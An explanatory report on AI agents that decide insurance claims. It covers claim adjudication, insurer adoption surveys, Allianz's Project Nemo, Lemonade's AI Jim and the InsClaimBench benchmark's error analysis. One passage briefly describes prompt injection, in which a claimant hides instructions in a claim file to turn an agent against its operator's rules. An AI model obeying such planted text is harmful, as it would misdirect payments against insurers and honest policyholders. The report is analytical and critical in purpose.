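# AI agents that decide insurance claims, and policyholders who respond strategically

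## How an insurance claim is decided, and what AI agents now do

Claim adjudication means deciding whether an insurance policy covers a loss and how much the insurer owes. Traditionally, employees called adjusters or claims handlers have done this by reading documents, inspecting damage and applying the wording of the policy. Insurers automated parts of this work with ordinary software long ago, and more recently they have begun to use AI agents for some of it. These agents are systems built on a language model that can read a claim file, look up information, run other programs and choose their own next step.

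The claimant and the insurer both have money at stake in a claim. Some claimants inflate or invent losses, and others word an honest claim in whatever way they think will get it approved. The insurer keeps what it does not pay. Measuring how well an agent decides current claims is therefore not enough, because the claims and the agent's instructions will change once people know the agent is there.

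### One claim, from report to payment

Suppose a washing machine hose bursts while the homeowner is at work, and the water ruins the kitchen floor and several cabinets. The homeowner phones the insurer or fills in a form in an app. The industry calls this report the first notice of loss. It gives the date, the place, what happened and what the water damaged, usually with photographs.

The insurer first establishes eligibility by checking a database to see whether the policy was in force on the day of the damage, whether it names the claimant and the house, and whether the owner had paid the premium. It is harder to establish what happened and why. A burst hose and one that dripped for a year can damage a floor in much the same way, and the adjuster has to work out which it was from photographs, a plumber's note, the owner's account, and perhaps a visit.

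The cause matters because it affects whether the policy covers the damage. A typical home policy covers a sudden escape of water. It also contains exclusions, which are clauses that remove part of the cover granted elsewhere, and one of them usually excludes damage from slow leaks and poor maintenance. A claim for the same stained boards can therefore pay several thousand dollars or nothing, depending on whether the leak was sudden, and the policyholder making the claim is best placed to know whether it was.

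The insurer then works out how much to pay. Say a repair firm estimates $8,000, of which $5,000 is for the floor, and the owner must bear the first $1,000 of any loss, called the deductible (in Britain, the excess). A policy that covers full replacement cost would pay $7,000. A policy that covers only depreciated value would pay $4,500 if the floor was halfway through its expected life. Whether it was halfway through is a judgment on which two honest adjusters could easily differ.

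The insurer also has to consider fraud. Exaggeration means inflating a real loss, for instance by adding an expensive rug that was never in the kitchen. Fabrication means inventing a loss. To detect either, the insurer can investigate whether the claim is true. Economists call this kind of check an audit. Interviews, site visits and forensic work on photographs cost too much to use on every claim, so the insurer must choose which claims to check.

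Finally, the insurer pays the claim, pays part of it or refuses it. A denial is a refusal to pay all or part of a claim, so a settlement that leaves out damaged cabinets counts as one. The policyholder can appeal, first to the insurer and then, depending on the country and the type of policy, to an ombudsman, a regulator, an outside reviewer or a court. The appeal rate is the share of denials that people challenge, and the reversal rate is the share of challenged denials that the insurer or an outside body overturns. Neither rate means much alone, because if policyholders appeal 1 percent of denials and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, more than 99 percent of denials still stand, whether or not they were justified.

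### How health claims differ

In health insurance, the provider (a doctor or hospital) often submits the claim instead of the patient, sending the insurer codes for the diagnosis and treatment. The patient may first learn of a dispute from a letter. The provider also has a stake in the result. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memorandum on a survey of health insurers by 16 US states, lists some of the practices that insurers use models to catch, including phantom billing (charging for care that nobody delivered) and upcoding (charging for a more expensive service than the one delivered).

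Health insurers can also refuse to pay before treatment, through prior authorization, in which they decide in advance whether to cover a particular drug, scan, operation or hospital stay. If a home insurer wrongly refuses the kitchen claim, a later payment mostly puts that right, but a patient wrongly refused prior authorization may get the treatment late or never. The insurer also has to judge whether the treatment is medically necessary, which is partly a forecast about the patient, rather than reconstruct a past event such as what happened to the hose.

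### Rules, scores and agents

In news reports and lawsuits, "AI" tends to mean any software used to handle a claim. The type of software matters here because different types can go wrong in different ways.

A fixed rule is an instruction written in advance, such as "refuse the claim if the policy had lapsed on the date of loss" or "pay windshield claims under $500 without inspection." The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone with access to the rule can see why a claim was paid or refused.

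A predictive score is a number that a statistical model computes from past cases, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent or the number of days of nursing care a patient will probably need. The score affects a claim only when a person or a rule uses it, for example by sending every claim that scores above 0.8 to an investigator. Much of the argument about scores concerns who chose the threshold and what managers told their staff to do with the result.

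A claims agent is an AI system that uses tools and some discretion to carry out several steps of handling a claim. Shift Technology, a Paris company that sells claims agents, describes one as a language model with tools for taking task-specific actions on its own, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026). For the burst hose claim, an agent might read the owner's report, look up the policy, notice that the plumber's note has no date, write to ask for the date, run the photographs through a damage-estimating model, request a fraud score and draft a payment. The agent works with rules and scores, and its operator can also use a rule to limit what it does, for example by blocking it from refusing claims.

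AI systems that handle claims vary in how much discretion they have. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor, distinguishes between a tool that waits for a person's prompt, an assistant that produces a complete output for a person to validate, and an agentic application that runs with little or no human intervention. Escalation means that an agent passes a case to a person with authority to decide it. Human review here means that a person examines the evidence and can change the outcome, so merely signing the result does not count.

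Two of the best-known American disputes involve UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which produces a score, and Cigna's PxDx, which applies a rule. Neither tool is an agent, but the cases are still relevant to agents because they concern what a company does with an automated answer. They are much less useful for understanding a weakness that comes from reading a claim. An agent takes in the claimant's wording along with the rest of the file, so the wording can affect the decision, whereas it has no effect on a rule that compares two dates.

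### What each side can exploit

The owner of the flooded kitchen knows whether the hose burst or dripped, while the insurer has to infer it. But the insurer wrote the policy, initially decides what evidence is good enough, and holds the money until it is satisfied.

A strategic policyholder is a claimant who adapts what they submit to how the insurer makes the decision, lawfully or not. The term covers both a forger who submits an invented photograph and an honest owner who has read online that claims describing damage as "sudden" succeed where those describing it as "slow" fail. Some claimants hire public adjusters, professionals who argue a policyholder's claim against the insurer. Public adjusters are getting AI tools too. The start-up Finch sells them a system that searches claim files for missing items and unseen costs. Claims Journal reports that when Finch compared a sample of insurers'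 estimates with public adjusters' estimates, the average difference was nearly 50 percent. This shows that the two sides can disagree widely without anyone lying, though it doesn't show whose estimates were more accurate.

An insurer keeps every dollar it refuses to pay unless someone successfully challenges the refusal. Regulators, courts and concern for reputation limit this incentive to some extent. Under US law, an insurer that unreasonably refuses or delays a valid claim acts in bad faith and may owe damages beyond the amount of the claim. But lawsuits and complaints depend on policyholders noticing the error and pursuing it, so an insurer that expects few appeals risks less by wrongly denying a claim.

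A claims agent works for the insurer, but both the claimant and the insurer can lead it to wrong decisions. The claimant can mislead it with forged evidence, persuasive wording or a hidden instruction, which is text placed in a claim file to make an AI agent act against its operator's rules (security researchers call this prompt injection). The insurer can misdirect it without telling it to cheat, by setting a threshold a little too high, or by carefully tracking the money lost to false claims while hardly tracking the valid claims refused.

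Human adjusters have always worked under both pressures, and agents mostly change the scale. A false story that fools an agent can keep working across every claim the agent handles until somebody notices, whereas a second human adjuster might reject it. A manager can also shift thousands of decisions with one edit to an agent's instructions, without having to persuade staff. Making an agent more suspicious will stop more false claims but also delay or refuse more true ones, so a single accuracy figure that combines the two kinds of error is a poor measure of whether either side is getting a fair result.

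### How far insurers had gone by late 2026

Most large insurers now use AI somewhere in the business, but very few appear to let an agent decide claims on its own. The most quoted surveys do not measure how many do.

The main US source on insurers' use of AI is a series of surveys by state regulators through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). According to the NAIC's overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, 88 percent of car insurers, 70 percent of home insurers, 58 percent of life insurers and 92 percent of health insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it. The NAIC has also reported that 84 percent of health insurers currently use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) breaks the answers down by department. For claims work, 80 percent of car insurers, 60 percent of home insurers and 54 percent of health insurers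 use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it.

Those figures are dated and rest on broad definitions of AI. The car survey is from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its definition covered only systems whose steps and results no programmer had configured in advance, which excluded simple rules but included speech recognition, image analysis and much else. The health survey's definition was broader and included generalized linear models, regression formulas that actuaries have used for decades. The uses the NAIC names in car and home claims are analyzing accident images, estimating the final cost of a claim, and detecting fraud. An insurer could do all three with scores, without using an AI agent.

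In the health survey, insurers were far more willing to use AI to approve prior authorizations than to deny them. Of the 93 companies that answered, 76 sell individual medical plans. For those plans, Humphreys reports that 52 companies named approving prior authorizations as a use of AI, 9 named denying them, and 29 named automatically deciding claims that show no sign of fraud. The counts seem to include companies that were still planning or exploring these uses, so they are a better guide to what insurers are comfortable with than to what was running in 2025. The preference for approval is somewhat reassuring, but a system that can only approve still determines which patients wait for a person to review their requests.

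The best recent figures on AI agents specifically come from Britain. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey of AI in finance. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80 percent had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). About 46 percent had agents that could act within predefined rules, 22 percent had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Deciding a claim would fall under what the survey calls approving customer outcomes, and no more than 9 percent expected to use agents for that, even counting plans for the coming year. The respondents include banks and investment firms, so the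 share among insurers alone could differ.

EIOPA (2026) surveyed only insurers, 347 of them in 25 countries, about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Nearly two-thirds were using it, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the 957 uses they reported, 64 percent were back-office jobs such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports. Only 84 were agentic, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), and most of those were at an early stage. The examples already running were chatbots that give information about a claim and systems that summarize customers' calls. Insurers expected wider use in claims within three to five years.

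A survey conducted for Sapiens, which sells software to insurers, suggests a faster timetable. Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026) reports that 67 percent of the senior insurance professionals surveyed by Research in Finance expected AI in insurance to operate with full autonomy within two to three years. In the same survey, 87 percent of insurers called agentic AI a priority and 16 percent had adopted it. The adoption figure is more useful because it describes the present, though it covers agents anywhere in the company, not just those handling claims. The 67 percent figure is a forecast, and Sapiens would benefit commercially if it came true.

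The typical insurer probably has a few AI systems live and many more on trial, which could explain why other industry surveys seem to contradict each other. *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Moody's found AI in production across core operations at two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers. A Capgemini report three months earlier found that most property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars and liability, were still running pilots, according to *Most P&C insurers remain stuck in the AI pilot stage* (Rodriguez, 2026).

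Several vendors say their products leave decisions to people. CLARA Analytics assigns a team of agents to each complex injury claim from first notice to resolution and says that adjusters keep control of decisions. OutSystems sells agents that take in the first notice of loss for car insurers and leave coverage, liability and payment to people, according to a sponsored announcement, Insurance Journal's *OutSystems Introduces Agentic Claims Solution to Modernize Policyholder Experiences* (2026). Swiss Re's ClaimsGenAI sorts the documents in corporate claims and raised more than 1,000 alerts about possible irregularities in its first year, but staff still make the decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. Shift goes further, reporting a 60 percent automation rate among early adopters and better than 99 percent accuracy in assessing claims.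 But the automation rate could include a lot of filing and form-filling, and the accuracy figure depends on whose decision counts as correct. Insurers that have let agents carry a claim most of the way to payment, as Allianz has in Project Nemo, have started with small claims, on which a mistake costs them little.

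## Allianz's Project Nemo and Lemonade's AI Jim: agents that handle small claims

Allianz, the German insurer, launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Home contents policies typically cover this loss. The claims are small, but thousands can arrive at once, when staff are busy with badly damaged houses. Nemo is a group of seven AI agents that process food spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars (AUD).

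### From a power cut to a payment

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (November 2025) gives the example of Laura, a customer in Adelaide who loses power for 20 hours. AUD 250 worth of her food spoils, and she files a claim online.

A planner agent starts the work, while a cyber agent oversees it to keep Laura's data secure. The coverage agent checks that her policy covers food spoiled by severe weather, and the weather agent confirms that a weather event matched her claim. The fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, though Allianz doesn't list them. The payout agent works out how much to pay and reports the amount to the planner. The audit agent then reviews the process and summarizes all the agents' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee's review comes less than five minutes after Laura files her claim.

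Before Nemo, a claim like this could take four days or more, because staff handled complicated claims first. Allianz reported in November 2025 that Nemo had cut processing and settlement time by 80 percent. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, reports that the overall time fell from around seven days to less than one. An 80 percent cut from seven days would leave 1.4 days, so Allianz may have used different starting points for the two figures. The agents need only minutes, so most of the remaining time is probably spent waiting for a person or for the bank. Allianz could make Nemo much faster only by shortening those waits, and the most obvious way would be to drop the human review.

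The project is still narrow. Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* calls it a pilot and reports that Allianz is considering similar agents for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage assessments.

### Who decides at Allianz

Allianz has described people's role in Nemo in two ways. In the November 2025 article, Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, says, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." The agents make recommendations, and a claims professional is always responsible for the result. In the March 2026 article, Allianz stresses other safeguards. Nemo escalates potential rejections to experienced claims handlers, employees learn to challenge the AI's recommendations, and managers have dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes.

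These could describe the same arrangement, in which an employee approves every payment and a more experienced colleague reviews every likely refusal. But the March wording would also fit a system that pays easy claims by itself and shows people only the rest. Allianz hasn't said it made that change. In *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*, also from March 2026, the company says employees "remain the final decisionmakers" and that a person takes over whenever a customer complains.

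An employee who decides every claim can catch both wrong payments and wrong refusals, but only if they look beyond the summary. Suppose Laura's power had come back after two hours and the audit agent had left this out. An employee who read only the summary would have no reason to question the payment. The dashboards can also miss errors, because if employees usually follow the recommendation, the AI's outputs will match the actual outcomes even where both are wrong. Allianz would learn more by having staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the agents' recommendations.

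Janssen's statement about payouts also can't apply to Allianz as a whole, because its German pet insurance business processed 49.7 percent of claims fully automatically in 2025. The owner uploads an invoice, software reads the text, and AI models check details such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy. The system sends claims it is uncertain about to a person and pays the rest, with simple claims paid within a few hours. Staff regularly check samples of its work.

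Allianz describes both systems as "human in the loop", although approving each payment is a very different job from inspecting a sample. Sampling can reveal a repeated error, such as software misreading invoices from one veterinary clinic, but it won't correct a mistake in a claim that nobody sampled. The pet system has more freedom to pay than Nemo, even though Allianz calls only Nemo agentic. This may be because the pet system follows a more fixed sequence of steps, which is easier to test, and because Nemo is newer.

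### What AI Jim settles without a person

Lemonade is an American company that sells renters, home, pet and car insurance, mostly through an app. It had about 3.5 million customers in the third quarter of 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*). Customers file claims by chatting with a bot called AI Jim. Lemonade asks them to record a video explaining what happened, and they can support the claim with receipts, notes on where they bought an item and sometimes a police report. They then enter their bank details so that Lemonade can pay them at once if it approves the claim.

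According to Lemonade's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it filed with the US securities regulator, AI Jim took the first notice of loss without an employee 96 percent of the time as of the end of that year, and Lemonade automated roughly 55 percent of claims from start to finish. The second figure is much more informative, because taking a notice of loss doesn't involve deciding the claim.

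Lemonade pays many simple theft claims and standard pet claims almost instantly. In many other cases a person also reviews the incident before approval, and some property damage and liability claims take longer. AI Jim escalates a claim if it lacks the authority to settle it or finds something concerning, and assigns it to an employee based on specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. The employee sees suggested next steps, alerts about suspicious activity, information on the customer's behavior and, when possible, a determination of whether the policy covers the loss. This is far more than Allianz says its reviewers get, but reviewers at both companies start from the software's assessment.

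### The 2021 dispute over claim videos

In a May 2021 Twitter thread, Lemonade said that its AI analyzed customers' videos for fraud and could pick up non-verbal cues that traditional insurers miss, according to Claims Journal's *Lemonade’s Tweet About AI-Driven Fraud Detection Sparks Public Relations Crisis* (2021). Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who collects examples of what he calls AI snake oil, sarcastically thanked the company for its service. Others compared the technique to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull, Fortune (2021) reported.

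Lemonade deleted the thread within days. In a blog post, Lemonade (2021) called "non-verbal cues" a bad choice of words for facial recognition. The company used facial recognition to flag claims that one person had submitted under different identities, and human investigators then reviewed them. It denied using emotion recognition and wrote, "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims." It explained that AI is not deterministic and has shown biases across different communities.

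But in the documents for its stock market listing a year earlier, Lemonade had told investors that AI Jim resolved about a third of claims, "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention." KTVZ's *This $5 billion insurance company likes to talk up its AI* reports that when a CNN reporter asked about this, spokeswoman Yael Wissner-Levy replied that AI Jim was a brand name and that not everything under it used AI. Preset rules decided matters such as whether a customer had an active policy or whether the loss was smaller than the deductible. Lemonade would let the chatbot reject a claim using such rules, but not using artificial intelligence.

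I think this is a reasonable distinction for a claim below the deductible.

The result is arithmetic that the customer can check. It is harder to separate the rule's decision from the AI's if the AI supplies the fact that the rule uses. Suppose a model reads a customer's account of a damaged laptop and labels the damage as ordinary wear, and a preset rule then refuses all claims for wear. The model would have decided the claim, even though the rule issued the refusal. Lemonade's statements don't make clear whether any of AI Jim's rules work this way.

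In its annual report for 2025, Lemonade still tells investors that AI Jim often pays or declines claims within seconds. That is compatible with the 2021 explanation. The 55 percent figure may therefore include refusals as well as automatic payments.

### Allowed to pay but not to refuse

Both companies say they treat refusals more cautiously than payments. Allianz sends potential rejections to a person, and Lemonade says that only a person or a preset rule can reject a claim. The case for this caution is strongest when claims are small. If an agent wrongly pays Laura AUD 250, Allianz bears the loss, but it chose to use the agent and can absorb the mistake. If the agent wrongly refuses her claim, she loses the money and may not bother to appeal over that amount.

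It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. If Nemo's payout agent awarded Laura AUD 150 for her AUD 250 of food, Allianz doesn't say whether it would treat the 40 percent it denied as a potential rejection. Escalation also delays a claim, and Lemonade's facial recognition could unfairly delay more claims from people of color because, as KTVZ noted, the technology has proved less accurate at identifying them. A false match would send an honest customer to an investigator while other customers were paid in seconds. The rule also gives claimants a reason to learn which claims the agent pays and to tailor their own to match.

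### Why a storm is easier to verify than a theft

Food spoilage is a good first job for a claims agent partly because some of the evidence comes from outside the claim. Laura can exaggerate what was in her fridge, but she can't easily alter the weather record for Adelaide. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz* says the weather agent compares the customer's account with meteorological databases, which is more detail than Allianz gives. This check costs almost nothing to repeat and doesn't depend on how persuasively the customer writes, but there is no similar outside record for the burst hose in the kitchen.

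The weather record can show that a storm hit Laura's area, but not whether her power failed, how long it was off or what she had in the fridge. A record from the electricity company would be better evidence of the outage, though Allianz doesn't mention using one. During a large storm, everyone in the area would pass the weather check, including people whose power stayed on. The check should work well against invented storms but do little to catch exaggerated losses, for which Allianz depends on the fraud agent, the employee's judgment and the small size of the claims. Allianz says customers request no more than AUD 500 in 95 percent of cases.

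AI Jim has less outside evidence for a simple theft. The customer supplies the receipt and the video, and a police report may record little more than the customer's own account. Lemonade therefore uses a fraud system it calls Forensic Graph to look for patterns across customers and claims. The company also tries to discourage lying. Customers sign a pledge of honor and choose a charitable cause, to which Lemonade may donate some of the money left over after claims. Lemonade also argues that people lie less when they can see themselves on a selfie camera. These ideas are plausible, but Lemonade itself calls the donation scheme "a new and untested concept" in its annual report, and the donations require board approval.

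A pet claim falls somewhere between the two. A vet issues the invoice and has records that an insurer could check, but the owner usually submits it. Matching the date and policy number catches a misfiled invoice more reliably than a carefully forged one.

### Lower costs, but no published error rates

The financial case for automating small claims is fairly strong. Lemonade says it cut the cost of handling a pet claim from $65 to $14. At $65, handling a $250 claim would cost about a quarter of the claim. Across the whole business, Lemonade's claims-handling costs fell from 13 percent of premium to 7 percent over the three years to the third quarter of 2025, while the number of claims rose more than 2.5 times, according to Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability*. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Lemonade (2026) reported a record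 low of 5 percent, against an industry average of about 9 percent, and credited AI across its claims operation. With about $1.43 billion of annual premium, that four-point gap would be worth roughly $57 million a year.

The comparison with the industry is rough, because insurers that handle more injury and liability claims spend more on each claim. Lemonade's improvement over time is better evidence, especially as it reported record lows in every product line. But an insurer can cut handling costs by investigating less, so falling costs don't show that its decisions are good.

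The loss ratio, the share of premiums an insurer spends on claims, doesn't settle the question either. Lemonade reports that the ratio for its pet insurance has fallen by 39 points, but higher prices, healthier pets, better fraud detection and more wrongful refusals would each lower the ratio.

Neither Allianz nor Lemonade has published how often its system pays claims it shouldn't, how often customers receive a denial, or how much it loses to fraud on automated claims. Allianz also hasn't published how often employees overrule Nemo, which would be the simplest evidence of whether their review changes anything. Lemonade warns investors that its algorithms might overpay claims, and that denying claims or failing to pay them accurately could hurt its business, but gives no rate for either error.

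The companies could measure both errors without revealing how they detect fraud. They could thoroughly investigate a random sample of automatically paid claims, and have experienced adjusters reassess a random sample of refused claims without seeing the first decision. Allianz's staff already check samples of the German pet claims, so the company may have some of these numbers.

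## InsClaimBench: how accurately language models decide claims

Because Allianz and Lemonade don't publish error rates, outsiders have to rely on benchmarks, which are sets of test cases with known answers. *InsClaimBench* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 3,780 car, property and health insurance claims. It scored both the payment and the steps leading up to it, so readers can see where decisions go wrong.

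In each case the model judges about 23 individual rules as true or false, such as whether the loss happened while the policy was in force. The cases contain 86,656 of these judgments in total. The rules feed into three broader judgments, which the researchers call modules. The eligibility module asks whether the policy and the claimant qualify. The event and causation module asks whether an insured event happened and led to the loss. The coverage module asks whether the policy's limits and exclusions, or the law, rule out payment. The model also decides whether to pay and how much.

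The cases form 375 families, each with one base case and about nine variants. The researchers made each variant by changing a fact in the base case, which let them check whether a model changed the right judgments and kept the others the same.

### How the rules lead to a payment

Zhang and colleagues use a medical claim to show how they built the correct answers. The patient falls ill or is hurt during the policy's waiting period, an initial stretch when it doesn't normally pay. The event module still passes if the treatment followed an accident or the policy waives the waiting period. This policy has no waiver, but the module passes because there was an accident. An exclusion blocks payment only if the facts it describes are present, they relate to the loss, the clause is legally valid and no exception restores the cover. In this claim, an exception restores it. The insurer owes money because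 all three modules pass, as the benchmark requires.

The bill is 24,000 yuan. The policy doesn't cover 2,000 of this, and other compensation has already paid 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the insurer owes 7,000 yuan.

Some mistakes on this claim would not change the payout. A model that wrongly found a waiver would still pay 7,000 yuan, because the accident alone is enough for payment, but a model that missed the accident would pay nothing. The number of rules a model gets wrong is therefore a fairly poor measure of how much money is at stake.

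### Results for six models

The models come from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi). The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results in percent. The last column is calculated from their figures, as explained below.

| Model | Payment decision right | Decision and amount right | Single rules right | Every rule in the case right | Every rule right if errors were independent |
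|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.05 | 69.72 | 95.48 | 36.90 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.29 | 73.15 | 94.58 | 31.96 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.46 | 69.21 | 87.13 | 26.51 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 76.64 | 64.88 | 91.85 | 26.43 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.19 | 64.26 | 89.31 | 14.68 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.23 | 47.54 | 91.48 | 15.03 | 13 |

Even the best model made the wrong payment decision in about one case in five. All six models did worst on medical claims, deciding 65 to 74 percent correctly. Kimi K2.6 ranked narrowly first on payment decisions but last on getting every rule right, so an insurer that chose a model only by its final decisions could pick one whose reasons are unusually unreliable.

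The amounts are probably the easiest part to improve. In the comparisons between paired cases, Zhang and colleagues marked an amount correct only if it was within one yuan or 0.01 percent of the right answer, so a small arithmetic error counts as a failure. An insurer could have ordinary software do the arithmetic, but that wouldn't help if the model had included the wrong expenses.

The biggest gap in these results is that they don't separate wrong refusals from wrong payments, so readers can't tell whether a model's mistakes would mostly cost policyholders or the insurer.

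### How small errors add up

GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.48 percent of single rules correctly, but it got every rule right in only 36.90 percent of cases. Nearly all of this gap arises because each case requires many judgments, and any of them can be wrong. If a case requires 23 judgments and errors are independent, the chance that all 23 are right is 0.9548 to the power of 23, or about 35 percent. By the same calculation, the model would have to judge about 99.5 percent of rules correctly to get every rule right in 90 percent of cases.

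The calculation fits DeepSeek V4.1 Flash badly. If its errors were independent and occurred at the same rate, only 4 percent of its cases would be fully correct, but over 26 percent were. Its errors must therefore cluster in certain cases. In cases where DeepSeek made any error, it made about four on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer than two.

A reviewer may find clustered errors more easily, because a file with many errors has more chances to look odd. Clustering also leaves more files free of errors. Scattered errors affect many files but are fewer in each, so a reviewer who samples two or three rules per file would usually miss them. GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly the more accurate of the two models, but its individual mistakes could be harder to find.

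Zhang and colleagues also had four claims experts decide about a tenth of the case families without seeing the reference answers. They report that the experts got 93.99 percent of rules right, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol, and 92.46 percent of cases. If a case counts as right only when every rule in it is right, all the experts' wrong answers (6 percent of the total) would fall in 7.5 percent of the cases. An expert would then have misjudged about 18 of 23 rules in each failed case, which is worse than tossing a coin for each rule.

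The case figure therefore probably measures something looser, such as whether the expert reached the right payment decision. If so, the models' comparable score is about 80 percent, and the experts are still well ahead. These two numbers aren't enough to show that people's errors cluster more than a model's, though this is plausible, since an adjuster who misreads the date of a loss will tend to misjudge every rule that depends on it.

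The experts also disagreed with each other on 8 to 9 percent of judgments, which suggests that some of the rules don't have one obviously correct answer. In these cases, a model's answer may be defensible even if it differs from the reference answer.

### What caused the loss

Every model was least accurate on the event and causation module, scoring between 70 and 76 percent. The kitchen claim depends on this kind of question, because the outcome is decided by whether the hose burst or had dripped for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly 92 percent accurate on both eligibility and coverage, but only 73 percent accurate on event and causation.

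Zhang and colleagues stress that errors about the event usually do less damage than other errors. When GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged the event, it also got the payment decision wrong 42 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for eligibility errors and 59 percent for coverage errors. But event errors were so common that they accompanied more wrong decisions than any other type, about 425 of roughly 750. An insurer that wanted to reduce the total number of wrong decisions would therefore have good reason to start with event errors.

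Models sometimes get the same rule wrong repeatedly. In property claims, GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged whether an expense fell under a contractual exclusion 44 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got a different property rule wrong in 77 percent of cases. This is so much worse than guessing that the model must be applying the rule consistently differently from the experts who defined it. An insurer could find such errors with a fairly small test and fix them by rewording the rule or giving that question to a person.

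### When a changed fact doesn't reach the payment

Claims change while they are open. Suppose the plumber in the kitchen case first writes that the hose dripped for months, then corrects the note to say it burst. An agent should change its answer about the leak, then its judgment about the event, and then the payment. The paired cases test each step.

Reliability fell from one step to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol was right both before and after the change for 84 percent of the rules that should have changed, but for only 68 percent of the modules. When the new fact should have reversed a module judgment that a model had gotten right in the base case, the six models' error rates on the new version ranged from 29 to 40 percent.

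Models sometimes got the payment wrong even after handling the new fact correctly. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs where a model judged every changed rule correctly in both versions and calculated the original amount correctly. In 9 to 19 percent of those pairs, the model still got the new amount wrong, including some where the amount should have stayed the same.

A human reviewer could easily miss this failure. The agent's summary could correctly state that the hose burst, and the reviewer could reasonably assume that the payment reflected this. The failure is particularly worrying in appeals, where policyholders often send new evidence. An agent might acknowledge a doctor's letter and still recommend the old amount.

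InsClaimBench used separate requests for the rules, modules and payment, so the models didn't have to build each answer on the previous one. An insurer could instead use a fixed formula to calculate the payment decision from the rule judgments. That would prevent the decision from contradicting the judgments, but a single wrong judgment could then cause the insurer to reject a claim that the model would otherwise have paid.

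### Right payments with wrong reasons

GPT-5.6 Sol made the right payment decision and judged every rule correctly in about 32 of every 100 cases. In another 48, it made the right decision but misjudged at least one rule. In 5, it judged every rule correctly but made the wrong decision, and in the remaining 15 it got both the decision and at least one rule wrong. About 60 percent of its right decisions therefore included at least one misjudged rule, compared with 84 percent for Kimi K2.6.

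Many of these errors are harmless, like the imaginary waiver in the medical claim, but others would matter to the policyholder. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs in which the correct amount stayed the same but at least one module should have changed. Under the formula in their worked example, any failed module reduces the payment to zero, so these claims presumably deserve nothing in either version, though for different reasons. Among the pairs where a model got both amounts right, it still misjudged a changed module in 27 to 68 percent. These percentages are rough because each model had only 111 to 147 such pairs.

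Suppose that, according to the claim file, the kitchen owner's policy had lapsed and the hose had dripped for a year. New evidence then shows that the hose burst. Based on the file, the insurer is still right to refuse the claim because of the lapse. But if the agent keeps citing a slow leak, the owner may pay for a plumber's report to dispute a reason that no longer matters, and may never send in the bank statement showing that she had paid the premium. Insurers also have legal duties to give accurate reasons.

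An insurer that only compares the agent's payments with final outcomes won't detect this problem, and checks on internal consistency won't reliably find it either. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to extract facts from medical records and other claim documents. It has to cite evidence for each fact, give a confidence score and pass checks that the figures agree. They warn that these measures can't fully prevent coherent but incorrect answers, because the model may have misread the document.

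The reasons an agent lists may not show how it decided, either. In InsClaimBench, the model answered questions about rules separately from the question about payment, so a wrong rule next to a right decision may just mean that the model reached the decision some other way. A reviewer has to compare a stated reason with the file to know whether it is true.

### How far the results apply to real claims

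The benchmark's files are simpler than real ones. Zhang and colleagues drew on real claim materials, but the files are synthetic text. They point out that real evidence may be missing or contradictory. The test also has no claimants who lie or tailor their wording to the model. Scores on real claims could well be lower, especially once claimants learn what the agent responds to.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the cases and was also one of the models tested, which might have given it an advantage. To check, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro write another set. Accuracy on payment decisions changed by at most 1.09 percentage points for any combination of model and insurance type, so the choice of writer seems to have made little difference. The check doesn't show that either model's files resemble those written by upset homeowners and busy doctors. Outsiders can't check most of the reference answers,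 because the full set of rules is proprietary.

An earlier study, *AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025), was much more favorable. It compared language models with insurance clerks on exam cases, tested them on simulated claims, and compared their assessments of real claims with those of a professional claims administrator. It reports nearly perfect results on simple claims and up to 94 percent accuracy on complex ones, often better than the human benchmarks. The models available in May 2025 were older than those in InsClaimBench, so the difference in results probably comes from the tests. In many InsClaimBench variants, the correct decision depends on one altered fact, which may make them unusually tricky. A food spoilage claim at Allianz is probably closer to the study's simple cases.

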